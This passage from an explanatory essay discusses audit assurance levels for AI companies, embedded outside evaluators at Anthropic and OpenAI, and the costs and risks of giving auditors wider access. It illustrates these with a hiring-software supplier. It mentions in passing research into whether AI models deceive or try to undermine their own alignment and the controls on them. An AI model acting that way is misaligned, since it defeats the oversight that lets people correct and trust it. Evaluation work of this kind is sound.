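In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a different scale for audits of the leading AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess the properties of one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation.

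Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for the most capable systems. Level 2 requires more non-public information and is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

The scale was not designed for a company like Penhallow, but it shows what customers cannot learn from an ordinary certificate, which is how much the auditors accepted without checking. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit looks at the organisation, as the scale's higher levels do, but it can rely heavily on records that the client selected.

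Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to accept standard terms that prevent them from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people to wait before moving between auditors and companies. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from more auditing. That is a reason to look for evidence beyond the paper, although its payment proposals would also restrict auditors.

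### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two leading AI companies have since let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and compared the evaluators to bank examiners who work full-time at a bank. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
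| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each organisation |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The evaluators publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's arrangements involve more organisations but address narrower questions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

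Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. The difference matters because an evaluator with a fixed scope can answer the agreed question thoroughly and still have no right to pursue evidence outside that scope.

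Redaction is less restrictive than a veto, but its effect depends on who decides what is confidential. A company could reasonably remove the details of a security measure, but it could also remove the one sentence that explains why a test failed. Apollo obtained a useful safeguard against this, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, but Penhallow's certification body has no comparable right. The safeguard lets Apollo at least tell readers if it could not see something important.

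The evaluators argue that they need to work inside the company because testing only the finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before release, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo benefits from this conclusion because it is one of the organisations that would get access. But the argument about procedures also holds for Penhallow, whose records can reveal decisions that no test of the finished program would.

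Access alone may not be enough. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

METR has also removed one of the financial ties. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR is funded by other sources and reported about $71 million in new commitments for the six months to August 2026. But the companies still decide whether to invite it, so it would fall short of the top grade for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. That grade requires that someone else appoint the auditor and that the auditor's access rights be enforceable.

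### The case against wider access

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Penhallow's training data and model parameters are most of what it has to sell, and the examiner who studies them this month may work for a competitor's certifier next year. Penhallow can sue her under a confidentiality agreement if she passes them on, but she will still remember what she learned.

Each additional organisation with access also gives attackers another way in. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A small certification body with a copy of Penhallow's data, including the CVs of thousands of applicants, might be an easier target than Penhallow.

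Six people working at OpenAI for four months is about 480 working days, or 35 times the length of Penhallow's whole certification audit. The company's own engineers also have to set up access and answer questions. A supplier with sixty employees could not afford this, and if the law required it, only large companies might be able to sell hiring software.

Embedded evaluators may also lose some independence by working beside the people they assess. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more hopeful. The right incentives made the same audit firms far more truthful, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. OpenAI's rules on disclosing conflicts and waiting periods address an evaluator's outside interests and next job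 more than friendships at work.

Secure access can reduce some of these risks. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Penhallow could also protect its secrets by running the examiner's tests on its own servers and giving her only the totals. Her evidence would then be weaker, because she would have to trust that Penhallow had run the right test on the right model. She could partly check this by slipping in a few CVs whose scores she already knew from a customer account.

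How much access an examiner needs depends on the question she is trying to answer. To calculate impact ratios, she needs only the scores, the applicants' groups and assurance that no records are missing. Tracing the cause of a gap may require much more. Penhallow could reasonably refuse a request for everything, but if it withholds the records behind a specific claim, the examiner should not certify that claim.
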